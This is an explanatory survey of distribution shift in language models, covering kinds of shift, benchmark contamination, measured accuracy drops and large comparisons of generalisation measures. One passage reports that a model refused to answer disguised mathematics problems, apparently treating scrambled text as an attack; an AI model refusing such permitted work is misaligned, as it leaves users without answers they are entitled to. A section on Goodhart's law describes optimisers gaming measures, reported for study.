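# Distribution shift in language models: which generalisation measures predict performance, and what happens when they are used in training

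## Distribution shift, generalisation measures and what counts as accurate

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers use to train or tune a machine-learning model and the data people later use it on. For example, people may use a classifier trained on film reviews to classify social media posts, or ask a chatbot trained on last year's web about this year's news. Models often do worse on such data. Measuring how much worse requires labelled examples (inputs with their right answers), which are expensive and sometimes do not exist yet. Researchers have therefore looked for generalisation measures, which are numbers that predict how well a model will do and can be computed without the new labels. The obvious next step is to train models to improve these numbers, but a measure's success at predicting performance is only weak evidence that training on it helps.

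### How developers train and test a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, an optimiser changes the weights step by step to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next in a huge body of text. The usual score is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each true next token, averaged over the text. A model that gave every true next token a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. Many papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is 4 in this example.

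A language model's training data consists of several datasets, because training continues in stages after pre-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines these stages as successive phases that each start from the previous phase's weights and have their own data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of six open models, describes a typical sequence. The largest model was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Mid-training then used about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens, with more long documents, reasoning and code. Post-training came last and combined fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, usually narrower dataset) on example answers with reinforcement learning, in which a checker scores the model's attempts at a task and the model is updated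 to make successful attempts more likely.

Developers test a model on text or questions kept out of training. They compute the loss on text, and usually accuracy (the share of right answers) or error (the share of wrong answers) on questions. Loss and accuracy don't always improve together. For example, if the probability of the right option rises from 0.3 to 0.4 while a wrong option stays at 0.5, the loss improves but the model's answer is still wrong.

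Training lowers the average loss on a finite sample, but developers want a low average loss over the whole distribution the sample came from. With enough data the two averages converge, as *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains, but this is guaranteed only if new examples come from that same distribution.

### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of an input x and its correct answer y is p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), where p(x) is how often each input occurs and p(y | x) is how probable each answer is given that input. Michel's thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts shifts by which part of this distribution changes.

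Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs changes but p(y | x) does not. For example, a translation system trained on news articles might start to receive social media comments. The vocabulary and spelling differ, but the correct translations of any given sentence stay the same.

Under **label shift**, the answers change in frequency, but the inputs for each answer look the same as before. For example, a sentiment classifier might be trained on a dataset where half the messages are positive. A company then runs it on an inbox where happy customers write the same way but send only one message in twenty.

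**Concept shift** is a change in p(y | x). *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a taxonomy of the field, gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software but may be praise in a review of mascara. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that moving the threshold between labels also causes concept shift. If someone raises the score above which a review counts as positive, some reviews change from positive to negative even though their text stays the same.

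Michel's thesis adds subpopulation shift, in which the data are a mixture of groups and only their proportions change, for instance from mostly American to mostly British English. The names of these shifts vary between sources. The NLP taxonomy uses "label shift" for what most others call concept shift, so the formula identifies a shift more reliably than its name.

Concept shift also sets a hard limit on what any generalisation measure can do. Michel's thesis mentions the extreme case, a yes-or-no task in which every answer flips. The inputs stay the same, so any number computed without the new labels is unchanged, while an accuracy of 90% falls to 10%. Every measure therefore relies on the relation between input and answer mostly holding. With language models, users can partly ensure this by adding context to the prompt. The NLP taxonomy notes that once the user states in the prompt that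 the review is about mascara, the labels no longer conflict, leaving a covariate shift or no shift at all.

### What "in-distribution" means for a model that has read much of the web

In the textbook case, a researcher splits one dataset at random, trains on one part and tests on the other. The test part is in-distribution (ID), and data from another source are out-of-distribution (OOD). For a language model, it is much less clear what the test data should be compared with.

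Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, propose defining "out-of-distribution" separately for each training stage. A coding instruction in an odd format, for example, may resemble the pre-training data but differ from the instruction-tuning data. If the model then fails, it probably has the knowledge but has trouble following the instruction. They also stress that outsiders can often see only part of the pre-training data, or none of it. The NLP taxonomy includes a category, "assumed shift", for studies that assume a shift without checking for it.

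The same test can be in-distribution for one model and out-of-distribution for another. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) measures "out-of-domain" perplexity on 11 collections of text, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a mid-training mixture that contains GSM8K's training problems. Its developers removed documents that share a run of 13 tokens with any test item, so the test problems are new to the model, but they come from the same source as problems in its training data.

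Such filters miss many reworded duplicates. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pre-training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for reworded versions of test problems. They found at least one for every exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python tasks, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a benchmark of competitive programming tasks. A 13-token filter would have removed 6.1% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP ones. When they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the puzzles in another benchmark, MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on the other half too. Accuracy on a related benchmark did not change, though the model scored close to chance there anyway.

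Even plain questions contain many word sequences that are missing from pre-training data. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) searched a pre-training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens for word sequences from NQ-Open, a set of ordinary factual questions. It found that 44% of the five-token sequences never occur there, such as "asked king to send him". *Contextures* (2025) argues that pre-training sets are so large that test samples outside them are very unlikely, which leaves only subpopulation shift to study. The counts contradict this if it is taken literally, as a claim about strings. It is more plausible as a claim about content, at least for popular benchmarks, but it cannot cover private documents or events after the training data end.

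Researchers work around the problem in several ways. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) treats novelty as a matter of degree, scoring a text by how often its six-token sequences occur in an open model's pre-training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a character-level model from scratch on machine-written stories without typos, then adds typos to the test stories. This guarantees a shift, but only in a toy setting. Most often, researchers take the fine-tuning dataset as the reference. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that the observed drop in performance may then reflect the distance from the fine-tuning and pre-training data combined. Studies also draw the borders between domains differently, as *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) notes, which makes their out-of-distribution results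 hard to compare.

### Three things a measure may predict

The generalisation gap is error on new ID data minus error on the training data. The shift drop is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy for the same model. Together with the training error they make up the OOD error:

OOD error = training error + generalisation gap + shift drop

A measure can track one of these terms closely and still put models in the wrong order on the sum.

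A measure that perfectly predicts the gap can still rank a worse model above a better one. If model A has a training error of 2% and a gap of 6 points, its error on new ID data is 8%. If model B has a training error of 10% and a gap of 1 point, its error is 11%, but the measure ranks it higher because its gap is smaller. Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, make this argument about language in particular. Image classifiers can often fit their training set almost perfectly, and when every model's training error is near zero, the gap and the test error are nearly equal. Language models usually fall well short of a perfect fit, and their training errors differ. *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training* (2023) shows the effect in data. It compares two measures of how far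 models differ in their outputs, "inconsistency" and "disagreement". Inconsistency correlated well with the gap and disagreement with the test error, and this difference shrank as models with high training loss were excluded.

The shift drop has the same weakness. Model C scores 90% ID and 75% OOD, a drop of 15 points. Model D scores 80% and 72%, a drop of 8. D looks more robust but gets more of the OOD questions wrong. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested measures on image classifiers in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*. Their own target was training accuracy minus accuracy on corrupted images, and they similarly warn that choosing the model with the smallest difference can favour one that is worse on both. Good ID performance does not guarantee good OOD performance either. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that two models trained on different corpora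 can reach the same ID loss and transfer very differently, because the loss measures only what remains unpredictable, not how much reusable structure the model has learned.

The right target depends on what the user wants to know. Someone choosing a model for a new kind of data needs OOD accuracy. The drop is useful to someone who has an ID score and wants to know how much to lower it for the new data. The gap is mainly useful for assessing overfitting.

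Robustness to later changes in a model's weights is also distinct from robustness to distribution shift. Further training or compression can make a model lose earlier abilities even if the data it has to handle stay the same. A measure that predicts this loss of abilities does not necessarily predict performance on shifted data.

### What each kind of measure needs

Measures also differ in what one must have in hand to compute them.

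| Needs | Examples |
|---|---|
| Weights only | Norms (overall size) of the weight matrices; the spectral exponent, the slope of a power law fitted to the largest eigenvalues of a weight matrix multiplied by its transpose |
| Weights and training data | Sharpness, the rise in loss when the weights change slightly; margins, the lead of the right answer over the runner-up; many generalisation bounds, which are proved upper limits on ID error |
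| Labelled held-out data from the training distribution | Held-out loss; ID accuracy |
| Unlabelled data from the new distribution | The model's average confidence; agreement, or how often two models give the same answer |

Weights-only measures are appealing for language models because anyone can download an open model's weights, even when the company hasn't released its training data. Of the 28 measures that Yang and colleagues compared, 16 need no data.

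The measures in the first three rows give one number per model, whatever the new data are. That number may help to choose among models, but it cannot show that a model will cope with legal text and fail on tweets. Only the measures in the last row can vary with the particular shift, which gives them an advantage in any comparison with the others. Nakai and colleagues note that one confidence method uses more information than their measures and also has a different aim, which is to estimate the accuracy itself.

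### Rank correlation, with four models

Most studies score a measure by whether it puts models in the right order. Suppose four models have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 on some measure, where higher should mean worse, and test errors of 5%, 7%, 6% and 9%. In five of the six pairs of models, the one with the higher value also has the higher error; the exception is the second and third models. If there are no ties, Kendall's rank correlation is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Here it is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Perfect agreement gives 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and an unrelated measure gives about 0. Spearman's rank correlation uses the differences between each model's two ranks and gives 0.8 for the same models, so figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same coefficient.

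The coefficient does not reflect the size of differences. The swapped pair adds one point of error here, but the correlation would fall by the same amount if it added twenty. A measure with a correlation of 1 may still not show whether the best model is right 95% or 55% of the time. That requires an estimate of accuracy, and the natural score for such an estimate is its error in percentage points.

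Pooling can also mislead. If the errors were instead 6%, 5%, 9% and 8%, with the first two models large and the last two small, the correlation over all four would be (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33, which makes the measure look mildly useful. But the measure only ranks the large models correctly against the small ones. Within each size, it ranks the two models in the wrong order. This is a case of Simpson's paradox. To guard against it, large comparisons use scoring methods that vary one training setting at a time.

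### When the measure becomes a target

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) distinguish two situations that produce the same correlation between a measure and generalisation. In one, a training setting such as the batch size (the number of examples per update) lowers the measure, and the lower measure makes the model generalise better. In the other, the setting lowers the measure and improves generalisation separately, and the measure has no effect of its own. The difference hardly matters for choosing among finished models, as long as new models come from the same kind of training. It is decisive for training, because in the second situation lowering the measure directly would not improve generalisation.

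Even a measure with some causal role can fail when used in training, because an optimiser will improve the measure by any available means, including ones that don't improve generalisation. One of the easiest ways to close a generalisation gap is to learn nothing, since a model that guesses has the same error on old and new data and no drop under distribution shift. A model can also raise its confidence by becoming more certain of wrong answers, and two models agree perfectly if both always reply "yes". Such cases are rare among models that developers trained for other purposes, which is why the measure correlated with performance in the first place, but training on the measure searches for them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to benchmark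 scores, which both models and their developers may come to specialise in.

Training experiments are the way to test whether a measure matters for generalisation, but their results are hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues give two reasons why adding a measure to the training objective might not help even if the measure matters: the extra term can make optimisation harder, or ordinary training may already be lowering the measure. If the modified training does help, the cause may be something other than the change in the measure. The most informative experiments compare runs that differ only in the added term, check that the measure changed, and then test both models on labelled data from the new distribution.

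## How much language models lose under distribution shift

The same model can lose nothing under one shift and most of its accuracy under another, so no single figure describes how much language models lose. The measured drops are also hard to interpret, because the new test items may simply be harder than the old ones, and the old items, or close copies of them, may have leaked into the training data (contamination). Contamination raises the in-distribution score, which makes the loss from the shift look larger than it is.

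Researchers can control for difficulty or leakage, but only one at a time. If they change only the form of each test item, its difficulty stays roughly the same, but the original may have leaked into the training data. If they use items written after the model's training cutoff, those items are probably new to the model, but they may be harder or easier than the old ones.

### Reworded and re-encoded problems

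Large models lose very little performance when a task is only reworded. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 task instructions into short facts and gave them to 15 models as bulleted lists. On average, the models kept 95% of the score they got with the original wording. Small models lost more. OLMo-2-13B kept 86.5% of its score and Llama-3.1-8B kept 91.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept all of theirs. The large models' results also suggest that little information was lost in turning the instructions into lists.

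Studies that look for damaging changes find bigger drops. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its accuracy at working out which of two named people a sentence refers to fell from 98% to 71% when they rephrased the sentence. Its accuracy at judging whether a price lies in a given range fell from 96% to 80% when they added typos, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 65% to 55% when they added distracting text. These figures overstate the typical loss, because Huang and colleagues chose prompts on which the model did well, then chose changes that hurt its performance.

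*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on much stranger text. It took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and disguised them in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of each word or writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. The correct answers stayed the same, and the prompt explained how to undo every disguise except one, which only inserted double negatives. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% and 53% for the open models Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B.

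The mathematics was no harder, but the models also had to decode the text, and some of the loss comes from failing to do so. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Some models also used much of their output limit on decoding. For one disguise, Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens, out of 32,000 allowed, and got nothing right. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, almost entirely because it refused to answer, so a drop in accuracy can reflect a model's policy rather than its ability. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training makes it treat scrambled text as an attempted attack.

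They kept the numbers in the problems fixed because, when a model fails on a renumbered problem, it is unclear whether its reasoning or its arithmetic went wrong. Numbers do seem to be a weak point. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) found that accuracy on GSM8K and AIME 2025 fell roughly linearly as the perturbations grew, and that perturbations containing numbers did more harm than those without.

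### Questions written after the training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date its training data are supposed to end. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on puzzles from a website where whoever posts a puzzle confirms the right answer. It compared 163 puzzles from 2020 or earlier with 56 from May and June 2026.

| Model | Accuracy, 2020 or earlier (%) | Accuracy, May–June 2026 (%) | Stated cutoff before May 2026? |
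|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76.7 | 66.7 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7 | 60.7 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.6 | 56.0 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 63.6 | 53.5 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.3 | 53.6 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | 56.5 | 32.0 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.9 | 36.5 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49.7 | 33.9 | No |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.6 | 19.6 | Yes |

Every model did worse on the new puzzles. The six models that could not have seen the new puzzles lost about 11 points on average, and the three whose training data may include them lost about 15. If the models did worse mainly because old puzzles had leaked into the training data, the first group should have lost more. This suggests that the new puzzles are harder, at least for weaker models. The evidence is weak because the standard error of each drop is about 8 points, and a training set may contain little text from its last few weeks.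 Sharma and colleagues say they cannot separate the two explanations.

Difficulty also seems to explain much of a larger drop in mathematics. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), a reasoning model with a cutoff of July 2024 solved 58.5% of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% of the 30 from 2025. It was right on every 2025 problem where it finished reasoning, but it finished less often than on the older problems. It sometimes answered older problems correctly without finishing, probably from memory, but this accounts for only about 2.5 points of the 22-point drop.

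*FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks AI agents to rediscover published research findings, compares tasks of similar difficulty from before and after the model's cutoff. An agent using GPT-5 scored 61.8 out of 100 on easy tasks from before the cutoff and 61.6 on later ones. Its score fell from 38.6 to 31.7 on medium tasks and rose from 18.2 to 22.5 on hard ones. The samples are small, but scores did not drop consistently after the cutoff.

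Leakage matters more when a question can be answered from memory. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) used questions about events, some of which were settled before a model's cutoff. Models were more accurate on questions about events already settled, by 5 points for GPT-5.4 Mini and up to 26 for Claude Sonnet. Removing the questions that might have leaked also changed how the models ranked, and the new ranking had a rank correlation of only 0.53 with the original.

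Whether models do worse on material published after their training cutoffs can depend on how the questions are written. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used a model to write multi-step questions from theorems in mathematics and physics preprints. Eight models scored 2.2 points higher on average on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. For example, o4-mini rose from 36.8% to 40.5% in physics. Three of the models were also asked to fill in terms blanked out of the abstracts of some of these papers, and all three did slightly worse on the later ones. On this test, o4-mini fell from 49.7% to 49.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 40.0% to 37.7%. The subject matter was the same in both tests, so the most likely reason for the drop is that the models partly remembered the exact text of the older abstracts.

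On some tests, models score much higher on material from after their training cutoff. In *ORQA* (2026), a set of questions about professional work, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.6% on questions with older sources and 76.5% on those with newer ones. The newer samples are small, and there is no obvious reason why novelty would help, so the newer questions were probably easier.

A stated cutoff doesn't rule out leakage either, because it usually describes the pre-training data, and developers may add newer material in post-training. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) makes this point about Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The model's stated cutoff is January 2025, but Google released it in February 2026, seven months after the physics olympiad on which the agent got its perfect score.

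### Other languages and specialist domains

There is less evidence on changes of language. When Huang and colleagues changed the language of the names in their two-person task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score fell from 98% to 83%. Its score fell less, from 90% to 86%, when they changed the language of a factual recall task. Translation keeps the facts the same, so harder content is unlikely to explain this drop, although the facts may have appeared far more often in English in the training data. Again, the researchers chose these changes because they lower performance. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) tested several models on altered mathematics problems in Bangla, and all scored below 34% on one type of alteration. That figure alone doesn't separate the effect of the language from that of the alteration.

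Specialist domains are harder to compare with everyday text because a medical or scientific test has no everyday version with the same content, but researchers can keep the task the same. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences based on image captions. OPT 30B, an older open model, scored 96.1% on new caption pairs and 76.8% on pairs from science exams. OLMo 2 32B fell further, from 98.0% to 60.7%. Some of each drop may be due to the science sentences being harder, or to annotators applying different rules.

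### Conversations instead of single prompts

Some of the largest drops come from giving a model the same information in several messages. In Laban and Hayashi's main experiment, a simulated user began with a vague request and then revealed at most one of the short facts per message. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the facts ran out, so the model often had several attempts. These are the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model they tested, out of 100:

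| Task | Original prompt | Bulleted list | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calls to software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Captions for tables | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| School mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summaries with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Scores fell by an average of 39% across all models and tasks, relative to the original prompt. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times and found that the models mainly became less consistent. The models' best runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled.

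The bulleted list is a useful control because it contains the same facts as the conversation, so missing information or harder problems cannot explain much of the drop. Leakage cannot explain much of it either, because a model that had memorised the original wording should also do badly on the list. The conversation differs from the list in that the model must cope with an incomplete request. Laban and Hayashi found that models tend to guess the missing details, answer too early and then stick to their first attempt. It is less certain that the drop counts as distribution shift, since developers also train chat models on conversations.

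*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model's own earlier replies contribute to the loss in performance. The study replayed finished conversations with each earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged". The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among tasks marked simply right or wrong, the change turned 51% of the failures into successes but 15% of the successes into failures. Earlier replies therefore matter a great deal in some conversations, but removing all of them recovers little on average.

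Newer models lose somewhat less. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, a news report on a follow-up by Laban's team, the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16 and Qwen3-14B lost 22. Comparisons between studies need care because GPT-4o lost 19 points in Li and colleagues' version of the test but an average of 28 over the six tasks in the original.

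Training can remove most of the loss in performance. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models to give the same answers in a conversation as they give to the full prompt. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92–100% of their single-prompt performance. This is further evidence that the conversations contain enough information to solve the tasks.

Results from real conversations are harder to interpret, because a follow-up is a different question from the first and may well be more difficult. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2.

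### One OOD test does not measure robustness

Many papers test a fine-tuned model on a single out-of-distribution dataset and call the model robust if it does well. Boglioni and colleagues tested whether such results carry over to other datasets. They fine-tuned four sizes of OPT and three of OLMo 2 to predict whether one sentence follows from another. The training pairs came from either SNLI, which is based on image captions, or MNLI, which covers ten kinds of speech and writing. Most of their results come from fine-tuning on only 128 examples, repeated three times.

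Boglioni and colleagues then tested each model on the other collection and on six other datasets. Three of these are ordinary. SciTail comes from science exams, WNLI tests what a pronoun refers to, and RTE is a general test. The other three are designed to mislead. HANS contains pairs for which simple rules of thumb give the wrong answer, ANLI contains items people wrote to fool earlier models, and PAWS contains sentences made to look like paraphrases by scrambling words. They removed pairs labelled "neutral", because datasets treat them differently. That left two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%.

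| Test | OPT 30B (%) | OLMo 2 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

These are the largest models in each family, fine-tuned on SNLI. OPT 30B loses 10 points on MNLI but does no better than guessing on PAWS, so testing it only on MNLI might make it seem robust. Which model looks better also depends on the test. OPT is ahead on MNLI and SciTail, and OLMo 2 is ahead on HANS, ANLI, WNLI and PAWS. A generalisation measure that predicts accuracy on one test could easily fail on another.

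A weaker claim might still hold: as a model improves on one OOD test during fine-tuning, it may also improve on the others. Simply correlating the scores would not settle this. Fine-tuning raises ID accuracy, which tends to raise all the OOD scores together, so almost any two tests would look related. Boglioni and colleagues therefore used **partial correlation**, which removes the part of each score that ID accuracy predicts. With made-up numbers, it works like this:

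1. Save the model at several points (checkpoints) during fine-tuning and test each one. Suppose ID accuracy is 60, 70, 80 and 90%. Accuracy on OOD test A is 56, 59, 64 and 71%, and on test B it is 51, 57, 61 and 63%. The ordinary correlation between A and B is 0.92.
2. For each OOD test, fit a function f that predicts its score from ID accuracy. The best straight lines predict 55, 60, 65 and 70% for A, and 52, 56, 60 and 64% for B.
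3. Subtract each prediction from the actual score. The remainders, called residuals, are +1, −1, −1 and +1 for A, and −1, +1, +1 and −1 for B.
4. Correlate the two sets of residuals. The result here is −1.

In symbols, the residual at checkpoint t is e(t) = OOD accuracy(t) − f(ID accuracy(t)), and the partial correlation is corr(e_A, e_B). Both tests in the example improve with training, but whenever the model does better on A than its ID accuracy predicts, it does worse than predicted on B. The study used Pearson's correlation, which uses the values rather than their ranks. It mainly fitted flexible curves in step 2, though straight lines gave similar results.

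The partial correlations followed no clear pattern. Some pairs of tests were strongly positively correlated and others negatively. The same pair could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, so the relation depends on the model as well as the tests. The average correlation did not grow steadily with model size, and it was similar whichever dataset the models were tuned on.

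The study covers only one task and two model families, with at most 32 billion weights per model and 128 tuning examples. Boglioni and colleagues couldn't establish whether the test items had been in the pre-training data, as most of their checks were inconclusive. Chance may have caused some of the sign changes, because a model's residuals are probably mostly noise where it scores close to 50%, as OPT 30B does on PAWS, WNLI and ANLI. The correlations are across checkpoints of a single model, so they do not show how well one test predicts another when someone is choosing between different models. The accuracy scores are better evidence for that, and whether OPT or OLMo 2 scores higher varies from test to test.

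## What large comparisons of generalisation measures found

To compare generalisation measures, researchers train hundreds or thousands of networks with different hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. These typically include the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), weight decay (which shrinks the weights a little at each update), dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training), and the network's depth and width. Researchers then compute every measure on every network and check how well each measure orders the networks by the target, which is usually the generalisation gap. The largest comparisons use small image classifiers, which take little enough compute that researchers can train thousands of them.

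### Three ways to score a measure

Suppose researchers train six networks, one with dropout and one without at each of three learning rates. The values below are made up, and the measure is supposed to rise with the generalisation gap.

| | Low learning rate | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout: gap (points) | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| No dropout: measure | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Dropout: gap (points) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
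| Dropout: measure | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The **granulated Kendall score**, which Jiang and colleagues introduced, varies one hyperparameter at a time. For hyperparameter i, take every group of networks that differ only in i, compute Kendall's rank correlation τ between measure and gap within each group, and average over the m_i groups. Then average over all n hyperparameters:

ψ_i = (1/m_i) × (sum of τ over the groups in which only i varies)

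Ψ = (ψ_1 + … + ψ_n) / n

In the example, the measure orders the three learning rates correctly both with and without dropout, so ψ is 1 for learning rate. For dropout there are three groups of two networks, with τ of 1, 1 and −1, so ψ is 1/3. The overall score Ψ is high, at 0.67, even though the measure wrongly predicts a smaller gap for the network without dropout at the high learning rate.

Ψ compares networks that differ in one setting at a time, which stops a measure from scoring well by tracking a single hyperparameter. Jiang and colleagues considered a hypothetical measure that ranks networks by depth and orders those of equal depth at random. Across their networks, it would have an ordinary rank correlation of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

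**Sign error** is 0 when a measure puts two networks in the right order and 1 when it puts them in the wrong order. With measure μ and gap g, it is

sign error = ½ × [1 − sign(μ₁ − μ₂) × sign(g₁ − g₂)]

Researchers usually train each configuration several times with different random seeds and average the sign error over the runs. An average of 0.5 is no better than chance. The example contains nine pairs of networks that differ in one hyperparameter. The measure gets one pair wrong, so its mean sign error is 0.11 and its worst sign error for any pair is 1.

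**Normalised regret** scores the choice that a measure would lead to. It is the distance between the chosen network's gap and the smallest gap available, as a share of the whole range:

normalised regret = (chosen gap − smallest gap) / (largest gap − smallest gap)

In the example, the measure is lowest, at 3, for a network with a gap of 6. The smallest gap is 4 and the largest is 10, so the regret is (6 − 4)/(10 − 4), or 0.33. The regret is this large even though only one of the nine pairs is ranked wrongly, because that pair includes the network with the smallest gap.

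### Forty measures on image classifiers

In 2019, Jiang and colleagues tested about 40 measures on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They varied seven hyperparameters, with three values each, and trained a network for all 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Repeats and a second dataset, of house numbers, brought the total above 10,000 networks. They stopped each run when its training loss reached about 0.01, because otherwise the training loss alone could have predicted the generalisation gap.

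The table shows the overall score for six of the measures, along with their scores for three of the seven hyperparameters.

| Measure | Overall (Ψ) | Dropout | Learning rate | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, with changes scaled to each weight's size | 0.516 | 0.148 | 0.762 | 0.824 |
| Sharpness, original form | 0.398 | −0.359 | 0.716 | 0.816 |
| Path norm (combined size of the weights along every route through the network) | 0.311 | 0.270 | 0.049 | 0.934 |
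| Number of weights | −0.154 | 0 | 0 | −0.909 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.341 | −0.833 | −0.718 | 0.526 |
| Spectral bound (based on how far each layer can stretch its input) | −0.434 | −0.762 | −0.665 | −0.908 |

Measures of sharpness, the rise in loss when the weights change slightly, did best overall. The top score of 0.516 is high for this test, because estimates equal to the true generalisation gap plus a random error of about 2 points would have scored 0.487.

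The spectral bound did worst. Whichever of the seven hyperparameters was varied, networks with lower values of the bound had larger generalisation gaps, the opposite of what the theory predicts. One could still use such a measure in reverse, but its success would not support the theory behind it.

The original form of sharpness had a good average score, but its score for dropout was −0.359. If there were no ties, it put about 68% of those pairs in the wrong order, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

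### Failures that an average hides

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objects to averaging for this reason. It argues that a theory of generalisation should give reasonable predictions for every change it is meant to cover, so the worst prediction matters more than the average. It compares 24 measures on 1.6 million pairs, using networks trained on the same two datasets with ten random seeds per configuration. Every measure predicted the wrong direction with every seed in at least one comparison, such as a particular change in depth.

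This is a very strict test. Among so many comparisons, one consistent failure gives a measure the worst possible score, so the result does not show that the measures are useless. Some of them had a low sign error in most comparisons. The results for each hyperparameter say more about where the measures fail:

- **Training set size.** Most measures correctly predicted that more data would shrink the gap. But some bounds based on the size of the weights rose with more data, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.
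- **Learning rate.** Measures based on the size of the weights did better than the others.
- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most comparisons. On CIFAR-10, none was much better than a coin flip on average.
- **Width.** Every measure had a worst sign error close to 1. Few comparisons were usable, because width hardly affected the gap. In only 328 of 4,000 was the difference larger than the noise.

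The result for depth conflicts with the path norm's score of 0.934 in Jiang and colleagues' earlier study. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that the two studies trained different kinds of network. For example, most of the networks in the earlier study used dropout, and those in the later study did not. A measure's score on one population of networks may therefore not hold for another. The earlier study also kept comparisons where the gaps differed by less than the noise, so some of its low scores for width may be weak evidence about the measures.

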